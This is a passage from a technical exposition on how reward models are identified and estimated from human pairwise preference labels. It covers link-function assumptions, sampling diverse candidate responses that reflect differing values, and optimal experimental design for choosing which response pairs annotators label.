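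To find the weight, the developer needs responses in which extra length offsets religious content. Suppose annotators prefer D to a version of B with length 1, but prefer a version of B with length 3 to D. The weight must then be between 1 and 3. With versions of every length, the developer could see the majority's preference switch at exactly 2.

Manski's 1985 conditions for point identification generalise this idea. Besides a rank condition, they require what *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) calls large support on a continuous feature. The fuller statement in *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) is that the feature must have a nonzero weight and be able to take any real value, whatever the values of the other features. There is then always a value at which the majority switches.

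Even this may not be enough for a neural network. Kallus observes that a flexible class contains many functions that agree on the sign of every gap but differ in shape. Maximum score cannot distinguish between them.

### Special regressors and large support

Arthur Lewbel's special regressor method uses a feature that varies widely to learn the curve itself. Fox (2017) works through the simplest case in *A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients*. A person accepts an option if w + e is positive, where the analyst observes w but not e, and the two are independent. The share of people who decline at a given w is the share whose e is below −w. As w varies, the analyst can trace out the distribution of e one point at a time, without assuming a curve.

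If w ranges only from −3 to 3, the data reveal the distribution of e only over that range. If e can take any value, w must be able to as well. *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (Kashaev, 2018) describes this full support as necessary and sufficient in the basic two-way case, although if e is bounded, w only has to cover its range. In simulations, Bontemps and Nauges found the support requirement crucial to the method's performance.

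Choices among three or more options raise another difficulty, which some proofs handle by "identification at infinity". Fox defines this as setting the special regressor to minus infinity for all but two options, so that nobody would choose the rest, and then analysing the remaining two-way choice. A developer who labels pairs already has a two-way choice, but the two responses still need a feature with large support if the curve is unknown.

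Language model responses rarely have a special regressor. In a study of shopping, price can serve as one because the same product can sell at many prices. The closest equivalent for text is length, but a model asked for a 2,000-word condolence message adds new content, so length and content change together. Readers may also like extra length up to a point and then dislike it, whereas a special regressor has to affect choices in the same direction throughout its range. The coordinates of a model's internal representation vary continuously, but they change together and are limited to the values produced by texts that the model writes.

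### A gap in the support

The values a feature takes in the middle of its range can matter more than its extremes. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, give a toy case in which item i beats item j if

(merit of i − merit of j) + X > noise.

X is a covariate, such as a measure of home advantage in sport. The true merit gap is 1, the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, and X falls only in the intervals (−5, −2) and (2, 5). When X is above 2, the merit gap plus X is above 3, which exceeds the maximum noise, so i always wins. When X is below −2, the sum is below −1, the minimum noise, so i always loses.

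The same results would follow if the merit gap were 0.5, 0.1 or any other value from −1 to 1, so unlimited data would not even show which item is better.

The information needed to identify the merit gap lies between X = −2 and X = 2, where there are no observations. At X = −0.5, for example, item i would win 75% of the time if the gap were 1 and 50% of the time if it were 0.5. Song and colleagues note that the data would identify the gap if X could take any value between −5 and 5.

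A logistic fit would hide the problem. If X is distributed symmetrically around zero and the analyst fixes its weight at 1, the fit gives a merit gap of exactly 0, whatever the true gap is within that range. Preference data has the same weakness when every pair contains a competent response and a broken one. Annotators pick the competent response whether or not it mentions prayer, so their choices reveal little about how they value the mention. Pairs with an obvious winner produce consistent labels, but a developer also needs closely matched pairs to learn about smaller effects.

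### Attention and default choices

An even split shows equal rewards only if annotators notice what distinguishes the responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

η + β × (reward gap).

The reward gap is the one annotators would perceive after considering all the relevant information. The multiplier β, which is zero or more, measures how strongly that gap affects their choices (it is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty). The term η is a default tendency, such as picking the first response or the more familiar format.

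Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Two equally good condolence messages are hard to compare because they are close. Two medical answers that differ only in a dosage, one of them dangerously wrong, may be hard to compare because the difference is hidden, if annotators do not check the figure. Annotators can split 50–50 on either pair, and under the Bradley–Terry model a 50% split means that the two responses have equal rewards.

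More labels don't separate rewards, attention levels and defaults. For any rewards and attention levels, one can set each pair's default to the observed log odds minus β times the reward gap. Even if all defaults are zero, any rewards that agree with the majorities can fit the observed log odds with suitable attention levels.

Differences in attention can also lead the Bradley–Terry model to the wrong ranking even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the best response wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, while the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time because the difference between them is easy to see. The fitted scores then rank the middle response first.

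In this example, the departure from Bradley–Terry is detectable in the data. The log odds around the triangle, from best to middle to worst and back to best, are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4. They sum to 2.0, whereas any set of scores would make them sum to zero. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. Measured by weighted squares, 4.2% of the total log odds could not be reproduced by any set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is good evidence of a small departure from Bradley–Terry, but it doesn't establish the cause, because merging votes across prompts and annotators can also create cycles, as Xing acknowledges.

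The absence of cycles does not rule out confounding. If annotators favour bulleted lists by the same amount in every comparison, the bias adds a constant to the score of each response with a list, so it fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and becomes part of the reward. Developers can balance out a preference for the response shown first by showing each pair in both orders. They have to change the conditions of the comparison to deal with low attention, for example by giving annotators more time or help checking facts.

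### Noise variance and anchor questions

Some responses get much the same reaction from everyone, while others get very mixed reactions. A Gaussian reward model represents this by giving each response a mean r and a standard deviation σ. The probability that the first of two responses wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that pairwise choices do not determine all these quantities. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice rates unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. With only three responses the problem goes further: three choice rates have to determine four quantities even after the analyst fixes the zero point and the unit.

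Their remedy is to add two "anchor" questions about individual responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let the thresholds for these answers be a and b, with a < b. If z_a and z_b are the normal scores of the shares who say yes, then

σ = (b − a)/(z_a − z_b) and r = a + σz_a.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 2. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, z_a is about 1 and z_b is 0, so σ and r are both about 2. If 98% call another response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, r is again 2 but σ is about 1. People would split evenly between the two responses in a direct comparison, even though 16% find the first unacceptable and only 2% find the second unacceptable.

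These formulas assume that utilities are normally distributed and that everyone uses the same thresholds. Fang and colleagues also took their anchor labels from external reward models and language models acting as judges, so the scale partly reflects those models. Their method did better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences, which suggests that the extra labels are useful. Putting human preferences on a scale would require anchor labels from the annotators themselves.

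### Partial return and regret

Reinforcement learning researchers earlier debated what people judge when they compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Most assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the clip whose decisions depart less from the best available ones.

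They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a penalty and the coming crash is outside the clip. The second has less regret. The two models would therefore infer different rewards from a person's preference for the second clip.

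Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Choices based on partial return do not guarantee this, for example when the clips last only one step. In a grid-world driving task, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model. The two models coincide when both clips start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance events. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the difference between the models matters mainly for unfinished responses or for clips of an AI agent at work.

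### Arguments for and against strong assumptions

A developer needs the choice model's curve because a policy with limited capacity has to trade prompts off against each other. Those trade-offs depend on the size of gains and losses, not only on the order of responses to each prompt. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) represent a language model as a set of strategies, with too little capacity to pick the best one for every prompt. They prove that, with any training method, the model can fall short of the best it could achieve by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies, even given unlimited noiseless comparisons. A strategy that is second best on every prompt may have the highest total value, but rankings do not show whether it does. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also proves that no method using only ordinal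 comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

A known curve supplies the missing sizes. In the running example, it turns a single 88% rate into a weight of exactly 2, whereas maximum score could only place the weight above 1 after all ten comparisons. Kashaev shows that assuming a normal distribution for one unobserved quantity can replace a feature with full support, even when all the observed features are bounded. The random coefficients logit theorem, which needs only local variation in the features, relies on a similar assumption. Without any such assumption, a developer training a model on a few thousand labels would often learn almost nothing about size.

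The drawback is that the fitted rewards look the same whether the data or the assumed curve determined them. The standard error from a logistic fit measures sampling noise assuming the curve is right, so it shrinks as labels accumulate even if the estimate is converging on the wrong number. The usual defence of the logistic curve is that it fits about as well as the normal one. That supports using either curve for pairs like those in the data, but it is a poor reason to trust either one's extrapolations, because two curves can agree closely on moderate reward gaps and diverge on large ones.

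### Refitting with a second link function

A developer can check how much the fitted reward depends on the curve by refitting it with a different curve and keeping the data, features and regularisation the same. The normal curve is easy to try first, but it is so close to the logistic that a curve with heavier tails is a more demanding test. Kallus also describes estimating an increasing curve from the data by isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function.

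The fitted rewards will be in different units, so the developer should compare quantities that do not depend on the unit, such as the order of responses, the ratios between weights, and the predicted choice rates for uncompared pairs. If the developer also compares trained policies, those policies should have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, because using the same β would make a change of unit alone look like a change in behaviour.

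Suppose the like-minded annotators choose C over B 73% of the time and D over B 88% of the time. Suppose also that the reward is linear and that we add a response G that is warm, secular and four units long. The table shows what three curves imply. The last curve is the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

| Curve | Weight on religious content ÷ weight on length | E beats B | E beats G |
|---|---|---|---|
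| Logistic | 2.00 | 98% | 50% |
| Normal | 1.91 | 99% | 46% |
| Cauchy | 2.87 | 94% | 82% |

All three curves fit the two observed rates exactly. They all predict that these annotators prefer E to B by a wide margin, so the developer can report that conclusion without specifying a curve, though it still depends on the reward being linear. Their predictions for E and G differ, so the developer should either report that the prediction depends on the curve or have annotators compare the two. If the annotators split evenly, E and G have equal rewards under all three curves, and the weight on religious content must be twice the weight on length.

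## Generating candidate responses that differ where people differ

Annotators can compare E with G only if both responses exist. Developers settle most of the support when they generate candidates, before annotators compare anything. Choosing pairs carefully makes better use of the candidate pool, but it cannot add a contrast that the pool lacks.

Suppose a language model includes religious content in 4% of its answers to "I'm struggling with a loss". If we sample four answers independently, the probability that all four are secular is 0.96⁴, or about 85%.

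### What each source of candidates varies

| Source | What varies | What stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | Wording, order, some details | The model's usual values, tone and format |
| Several models | House style, length, competence | Whatever the models have in common |
| Best of n against a random or worst sample | Quality, as the selecting judge sees it | Anything the judge ignores or the model rarely writes |
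| One request for several diverse responses | Whatever the request names | Features it leaves out |
| Edited responses | The edited feature | Everything else, if the edit is clean |
| Responses written by people | Ideas, values and style, all at once | Very little, so effects are hard to separate |

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found no steady relationship between the range of values in a model's responses and its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. Random word choice mostly yields new phrasings of the same answer.

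Best-of-n data pair the best of n samples with a random one or with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger n widens the reward gap between the two responses but lowers the connectivity degree, because the same few responses are compared repeatedly. For example, if ten responses are equally common and each pair contains the best and worst of n samples, the top response is paired with the bottom one in 1 of every 45 pairs when n = 2 and in about two-thirds of pairs when n = 16.

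In their simulations, large n gave better accuracy when labels were few, but n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points when labels were plentiful. With real Llama responses, the advantage of large n shrank as labels were added, but small n never became more accurate. They recommend a large n when human labels are the bottleneck and a small n when generation is.

That analysis assumes a single true reward. If annotators disagree, selecting by average score favours responses that nobody dislikes. In the running example, half the annotators would give E a reward of 5 and the other half would give it −3, for an average of 1. Everyone would give C a 2, so a judge reflecting the average would pick C.

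Editing gives the clearest contrast. If a developer adds one sentence about prayer to B, the result is close to D, and any preference between the two is about that sentence. In unedited samples, several features tend to vary together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that truthfulness and instruction-following correlate at 0.63 in UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset. In their experiments, a reward model trained on data with a correlation of 0.6 predicted 67.8% of choices in similar data but only 59.7% where the correlation was negative. However, editing requires the developer to know which feature to change, and a clumsy edit adds a difference in quality.

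People write more varied responses than models do, but at a much higher cost. Mixing the two sources can also confound content with length. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), model responses averaged 2,337 characters and human ones 585. If most of the religious responses in a pool came from people, religious content would be badly confounded with brevity.

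### How similar model responses are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per prompt from each of 25 models for *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

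Any two answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so these numbers mean little without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

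Davey and colleagues compared how similar responses were within and across 23 open-weight models and between people, using 390 prompts in 13 languages and about three human answers to each prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 for repeated samples from one model, 0.750 for different models and 0.657 for different people. Sampling from different models therefore closes only about half of the gap between resampling one model and asking several people.

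When training a reward model, how much the candidate responses differ overall matters less than how much they differ in the features people disagree about. For example, two condolence messages can use different metaphors and still be equally secular.

### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues measured variation in values directly. The prompt in the running example comes from their paper. They focused on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize autonomy, tolerance and participation.

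The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. For each prompt, they had Llama-3.3-70B write responses reflecting different values, then hand-picked one from each end of a value dimension and a balanced one. The model's default answer was the fourth option. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each of the 15,000 participants chose a favourite response to each of 20 prompts.

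About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Choosing the traditional or survival response scored 0, the balanced one 0.5, and the secular-rational or self-expression one 1. The researchers then averaged each person's scores. In every country, the averages clustered around the middle but spread into all four corners. The distributions were similar across the five countries, so the differences were mostly between people in the same country.

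Then 21 language models answered the same prompts, 20 times each at a temperature of 1. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions, and only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

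The 41% figure should be read with some caution. Participants picked the default answer from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, and the main analysis excludes those choices because the default usually duplicated the secular-rational or self-expression option. The figure therefore compares models with what people chose when they passed over a typical model answer. Excluding the defaults also leaves few choices per person, roughly three on each dimension in the United States. Someone picking at random among the other three options would usually get an average score within about 0.24 of the middle, so part of the spread could be chance rather than lasting disagreement.

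The evidence about the models' own output does not depend on those scores. When the researchers drew four temperature samples, the set contained a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. When they instead asked each model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", those rates rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not mention traditional or survival values.

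### Training on the different candidate sets

Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, which they considered the most diverse open preference dataset, to test whether the missing responses affect learning. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 responses. Participants opened each conversation with their own prompt and rated up to four responses, drawn from 21 models that were leading in 2023 (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

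Zhang and colleagues kept 6,071 of the opening prompts and built three sets of candidates: temperature samples from one Llama model, the original responses from PRISM's 21 models, and four diverse responses generated by a single request to Llama. A GPT-4o judge then relabelled each set by choosing the response closest to a target value. The researchers trained two Llama models on the relabelled data by imitating the chosen responses, by DPO, and by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the policy's own responses. They also tried putting ten chosen responses in the prompt.

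The table gives the range of win rates against the original model across the six fine-tuned versions, where 50% means no change.

| Target value | One model, temperature samples | 21 models, temperature samples | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
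| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

The paper describes this as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which overstates the gain in the secular-rational row. The gains there may be small because the original models already gave secular-rational answers. The diverse candidates beat the 21-model candidates in 31 of 32 comparisons, including those using versions that were only given examples in the prompt. The exception was the smaller Llama model prompted with survival-oriented examples.

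The experiment tested whether training could pick up the preference of one judge, which both labelled the data and scored the trained models, so the judge's errors matter less than usual. It therefore does not show that human preferences, which are noisier and mixed, would be as easy to learn. The GRPO runs are not quite a fair comparison because they used different KL penalties for different candidate sets, often stronger ones for the temperature samples. DPO shows similar gains without that problem. The researchers regard the failure of ordinary sampling as their stronger result, since they tested the remedy on only two value dimensions.

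### Why 21 models did not help

Drawing candidates from several models helps only if some of them often write what the others rarely do. If every model has a 4% chance of writing a traditional response, a set of four responses contains at least one 15% of the time, whether the four come from one model or four. This describes the 21 models in the survey fairly well. Responses from PRISM's 21 models, an older group, helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but far less than the diverse request did.

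Zhang and colleagues call their remedy negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The correlation can explain only part of the improvement. If each sample has a chance p of being traditional, four independent samples include a traditional one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Spreading the traditional responses as evenly as possible across sets would raise this to 4p, or to 1 if 4p is greater than 1. This is at most 1.46 times the probability under independent sampling, so spreading alone could have raised coverage from 15% to at most 22%. Most of the rise to 60% must have come from the instruction making traditional responses more common.

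The models could evidently already write such responses but had to be prompted to, so the wording of the request matters a good deal. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts asking for creative or unexpected metaphors. The responses spread out in embedding space, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 under the strongest prompts, and the change was not statistically significant.

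Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. On the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three diverse responses and a default one. On later turns, all four came from a prompt asking for diverse responses. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice.

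Varying the values that responses express does little to vary their other features. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports grades of how far each response agreed with the user in 9,432 English pairs from the dataset. The two responses were equally agreeable in 67.8% of the pairs. The remaining third still provides some evidence of how people feel about being agreed with, but a developer mainly interested in flattery would do better to request responses that vary in flattery.

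### Whether prompted diversity is caricature

A model asked for diverse values may produce stereotypes instead of positions that people hold. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, collected people's word associations for inkblots and abstract art. A classifier given these associations correctly identified which of two groups a person belonged to, such as Republicans or Democrats, only 46–60% of the time. When given two language models' predictions of each group's associations, the classifier was right 71–99.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on real participants' answers did not solve the problem.

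Both models were small and are now old. Inkblots are also a hard case because the groups barely differed, so any sharp difference had to be invented, whereas people do differ over religion in a condolence message. Still, other work has found similar problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found flatter portrayals of some marginalised groups, and a review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), concludes that prompted viewpoints often capture only a group's average or reproduce outsiders' stereotypes.

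Candidate responses only need to differ on the disputed feature. Unlike simulated people, they do not need to represent anyone accurately, because real annotators decide whether to accept them. The instruction used to generate responses for Community Alignment names no groups and prohibits opening phrases like "As a X".

Caricature is harmful when it changes the contrast that annotators see. If every religious candidate resembles E, people who would welcome only a passing mention of prayer will reject them all, and a linear reward model will give D a lower score too. A good pool needs mild versions as well as strong ones, and lightly editing a default answer is one way to produce the mild ones.

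Another option is to start from what people have said. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models information about a person either as an explicit profile or spread through a dialogue. The models homogenised individuals at a rate of 66% with profiles and 44% with dialogues, compared with a human baseline of 50%. Developers might similarly use annotators' written explanations to generate candidates, though nobody in these studies tried that.

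### What rare responses cost in labels

Collecting labels on rare kinds of responses leaves fewer labels for distinctions that more users may care about. This is a reasonable concern, given that Americans in the survey chose the default answer 61% of the time.

How much variety the responses need depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. If annotators label 10,000 random pairs from the earlier model, which writes a religious response 4% of the time, about 770 pairs will contrast a religious response with a secular one. That is plenty to estimate the average preference of the whole population. But a group making up 5% of the annotators would label only about 38 of those pairs. If its members had a weight of +2 on religious content, the standard error on that weight would be about 0.5, even if the pairs differed in nothing else.

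Now suppose each set of four contains exactly one religious response. Half of all possible pairs then compare a religious response with a secular one, the small group labels about 250 of them, and the standard error falls to about 0.2. The extra labels still help answer other questions, as long as the religious and secular responses also vary in length and warmth.

### Overlap between annotators and content

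A pool of responses can contain all the right variation and still fail to show how people differ if different people see different parts of it. Suppose the annotators with a weight of +2 on religious content write prompts about prayer, and so compare only D with E. Those with a weight of −2 write prompts about counselling and compare only A, B and C. These pairs would identify every weight if everyone had the same ones, but the only evidence about religious content comes from the people who like it. A model fitted to the merged data would learn a weight of +2 and apply it to everyone.

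Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a condition that rules this out, which they call overlap or conditional positivity. It requires every relevant combination of prompt and responses to have a positive chance of appearing within each group of annotators. The groups can see different texts as long as the features that affect their choices overlap. The condition is sufficient, but stronger assumptions about the reward can sometimes replace it. In the linear example, it would be enough for each group's own comparisons to have rank 3.

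One experiment tested the effect on a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with synthetic labels for both objectives on every pair. In the most extreme training set, annotators judging helpfulness saw only helpfulness prompts, and those judging harmlessness saw only harmlessness prompts. Three reward models, all told which objective each annotator had, did well on combinations of prompt type and objective seen in training, but their accuracy on unseen combinations was just below 55%. Adding more mixed examples improved all three, and a model with a shared representation and a separate output for each objective gained more from them. None of the designs made up for a complete lack of overlap.

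Letting people write their own prompts makes a dataset more realistic but reduces overlap. PRISM participants chose their own topics, and after the first turn they saw responses only from the model they had just preferred, which tied the content more closely to the person. Community Alignment combines annotators' own prompts with a fixed set, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. Shared prompts let a developer check whether each group has seen the contrasts that matter, if the dataset records who gave each label.

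## Choosing which pairs to label before any labels arrive

Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, so 10,000 prompts give a developer 450,000 pairs, usually far more than the budget covers. In optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, a design assigns each pair a share q of the labels. The developer calculates how precisely each design would estimate the reward, then picks one before labeling starts.

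### What the information matrix measures

With a linear reward, the calculation uses the information matrix. Averaged over labels, it is

M = Σ q · p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where p is the probability that the first response in a pair wins and d is the pair's feature difference. With n labels, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is roughly M⁻¹/n, so more information means smaller errors.

Each pair contributes two factors, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*. The first, d dᵀ, grows with the difference between the responses. The second, p(1 − p), is the variance of the answer and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes certain. They compare a pair whose answer is certain to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which teaches us little about either player.

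Designs differ in which directions they measure well, so a developer needs a criterion for ranking them. D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights. It protects against leaving a direction unmeasured, because the determinant would then be zero. The resulting design also doesn't depend on the units of the features.

A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the separate weights. The worst-measured weights dominate this sum, so the criterion favours pairs that reduce their variance. But the choice of pairs changes if the developer measures length in words instead of pages.

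Prediction-weighted criteria minimise tr(W M⁻¹), where W is the average of d dᵀ over the pairs whose reward gaps the developer wants to predict. They prioritise accuracy where the reward model will be used, at the expense of larger errors elsewhere. G-optimality, a stricter criterion, minimises the largest prediction variance.

### The equivalence theorem

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that D-optimality and G-optimality have the same optimal designs in ordinary regression, where every observation is equally noisy. With k weights, a design meets both criteria exactly when the largest value of dᵀM⁻¹d is k. The average of this quantity over the design's observations is always k, so the largest value cannot be lower.

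The theorem lets developers check whether any other allocation has a larger determinant by calculating one number for each available pair, without searching all allocations. Kiefer and Wolfowitz suggested guessing a simple family of designs, finding its best member, and then using the theorem's condition to test whether that member is the best of all designs.

Preference labels are not equally noisy, so the condition needs an extra factor. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, give the version for a separate score per response. In terms of k weights, a design is D-optimal when

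p(1 − p) · dᵀM⁻¹d ≤ k

for every available pair, with equality for the pairs it uses.

The running example has three weights, so the check value must not exceed 3. The D-optimal design uses five of the ten pairs for the annotators whose weights on length, warmth and religious content are 1, 1 and 2.

| Pair | Win rate of the preferred response | Share of labels | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 25% | 3.0 |
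| C and D | 73% | 23% | 3.0 |
| A and C | 73% | 21% | 3.0 |
| B and C | 73% | 19% | 3.0 |
| C and E | 95% | 12% | 3.0 |
| A and D | 88% | none | 2.9 |
| B and D | 88% | none | 2.7 |
| D and E | 88% | none | 2.7 |
| B and E | 98% | none | 1.8 |
| A and E | 98% | none | 1.7 |

A developer who spread labels evenly over all ten pairs would need about a third more of them to reach the same determinant.

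However, the D-optimal design no longer guarantees the best worst-case prediction. *On the equivalence of D and G-optimal designs in heteroscedastic models* (Wong, 1995) shows that when the noise varies between observations, the two criteria agree only under stringent conditions. In the example, 1,000 labels would give a standard error of 0.11 for the gap between A and B and 0.31 for the gap between A and E. The low check value for A and E means that labelling this pair would be inefficient, not that the design measures its gap well.

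### Near-duplicates and foregone conclusions

A one-feature example shows how the two factors trade off. If the feature's weight is 1, the reward gap equals the feature difference d, and a label carries information d² s(d)(1 − s(d)) about the weight.

| Feature difference d | Win rate | Information about the reward gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.010 |
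| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The best difference is 2.4, where annotators agree about 92% of the time. Near-duplicates with a difference of 0.2 need 44 times as many labels for the same precision, and pairs with a difference of 8 need about 20 times as many. The second figure is, if anything, too low, because with 1,000 labels at a difference of 8, there is a 72% chance that nobody picks the weaker response, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate infinite.

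The third column explains why some researchers recommend close calls instead. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Xing likewise shows that a label carries the most information about a reward gap when annotators split evenly. That is correct for the gap itself. But a developer who wants the weight has to divide the gap by d, and when d is small this magnifies the error. (Xing also finds that halving the attention multiplier cuts the information to a quarter at the same choice rate, so a close call that annotators barely inspect is a poor use of a label.)

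### Utility balance in choice experiments

Market researchers faced the same trade-off when designing product surveys. They had usually built their designs as if every coefficient were zero, which treats every choice as an even split. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that a reasonable advance guess at the coefficients allows a better design, with options closer in overall appeal, which they called utility balance. Across five designs, utility balance reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%.

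Utility balance alone would favour near-duplicates or, in the one-feature case, pairs with no difference in that feature. Huber and Zwerina's measure avoids this by trading balance off against three other principles, including orthogonality, meaning that the features vary independently.

When responses vary in several features, a pair can differ greatly in one feature and still split annotators evenly. Take E and G from the earlier comparison of choice curves, where G is warm, secular and four units long. The like-minded annotators split evenly between them because G's extra length offsets E's religious content. If the developer already knows the weight on length, each label on this pair carries 14 times as much information about the weight on religious content as a label on B and E, where annotators make the same choice 98% of the time. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*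 (Kanninen, 2002) applies this idea to D-optimal surveys by using one attribute to adjust the choice probabilities.

Evidence from reward modelling also favours counting both factors. Shen and colleagues collected labels in rounds, using existing reward models in place of annotators. Choosing pairs by D-optimality gave better and more stable reward models than choosing the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie, those with the widest predicted gaps, or those with the most varied feature differences regardless of p.

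### Designs that depend on the unknown weights

The best design depends on p, which depends on the weights that the developer wants to estimate from the labels. The developer therefore has to guess the weights first, and statisticians call the resulting design locally optimal because it is optimal for that particular guess.

The best design can depend heavily on the rewards. Kahle and colleagues prove that, when each response has its own score, any D-optimal design using the minimum number of pairs is a chain that links each response to its neighbours. If the rewards are evenly spaced, their condition makes the chain in reward order optimal once each response beats the next about 74% of the time. If the rewards are all equal, the best design spreads labels evenly over every pair. Chains were among the worst designs in the simulations by Shah and colleagues described earlier, so a developer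 needs some idea of the rewards to pick the right graph.

Underestimating a feature's weight loses more information than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose a developer with one feature assumes a weight of 1 and labels pairs that differ by 2.4. If the true weight is a third of that assumed, each label provides 31% of the information that the best design would give. If the true weight is three times the assumed one, each label provides 9%, because annotators nearly always agree. A developer who is unsure of the weight should therefore include some pairs with smaller differences.

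The simplest remedy is to assume that all weights are zero. In the running example, the D-optimal design then divides labels evenly among the six pairs formed by A, B, C and E. For the like-minded annotators, this design requires 28% more labels than the one in the table and is hardly better than using all ten pairs.

A pilot study can provide a better guess. *Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* ran pilot surveys that assumed zero for every coefficient, then used the estimates and standard errors in a Bayesian design for the main survey. A Bayesian design averages the criterion over a range of plausible weights, which protects against a poor estimate. Kahle and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, which is to use a small screening experiment to find out which region the parameters fall in and then use the design that is optimal there. Huber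 and Zwerina found that when prior estimates were badly wrong, the gains from using them shrank but remained substantial.

A pilot can still be misleading if annotators have opposite preferences that cancel when their answers are merged, as with E and B in the running example. The pilot would show an even split, so the pair would score as highly informative under the formula. But each annotator picks their preferred response 98% of the time, so an answer shows which response they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

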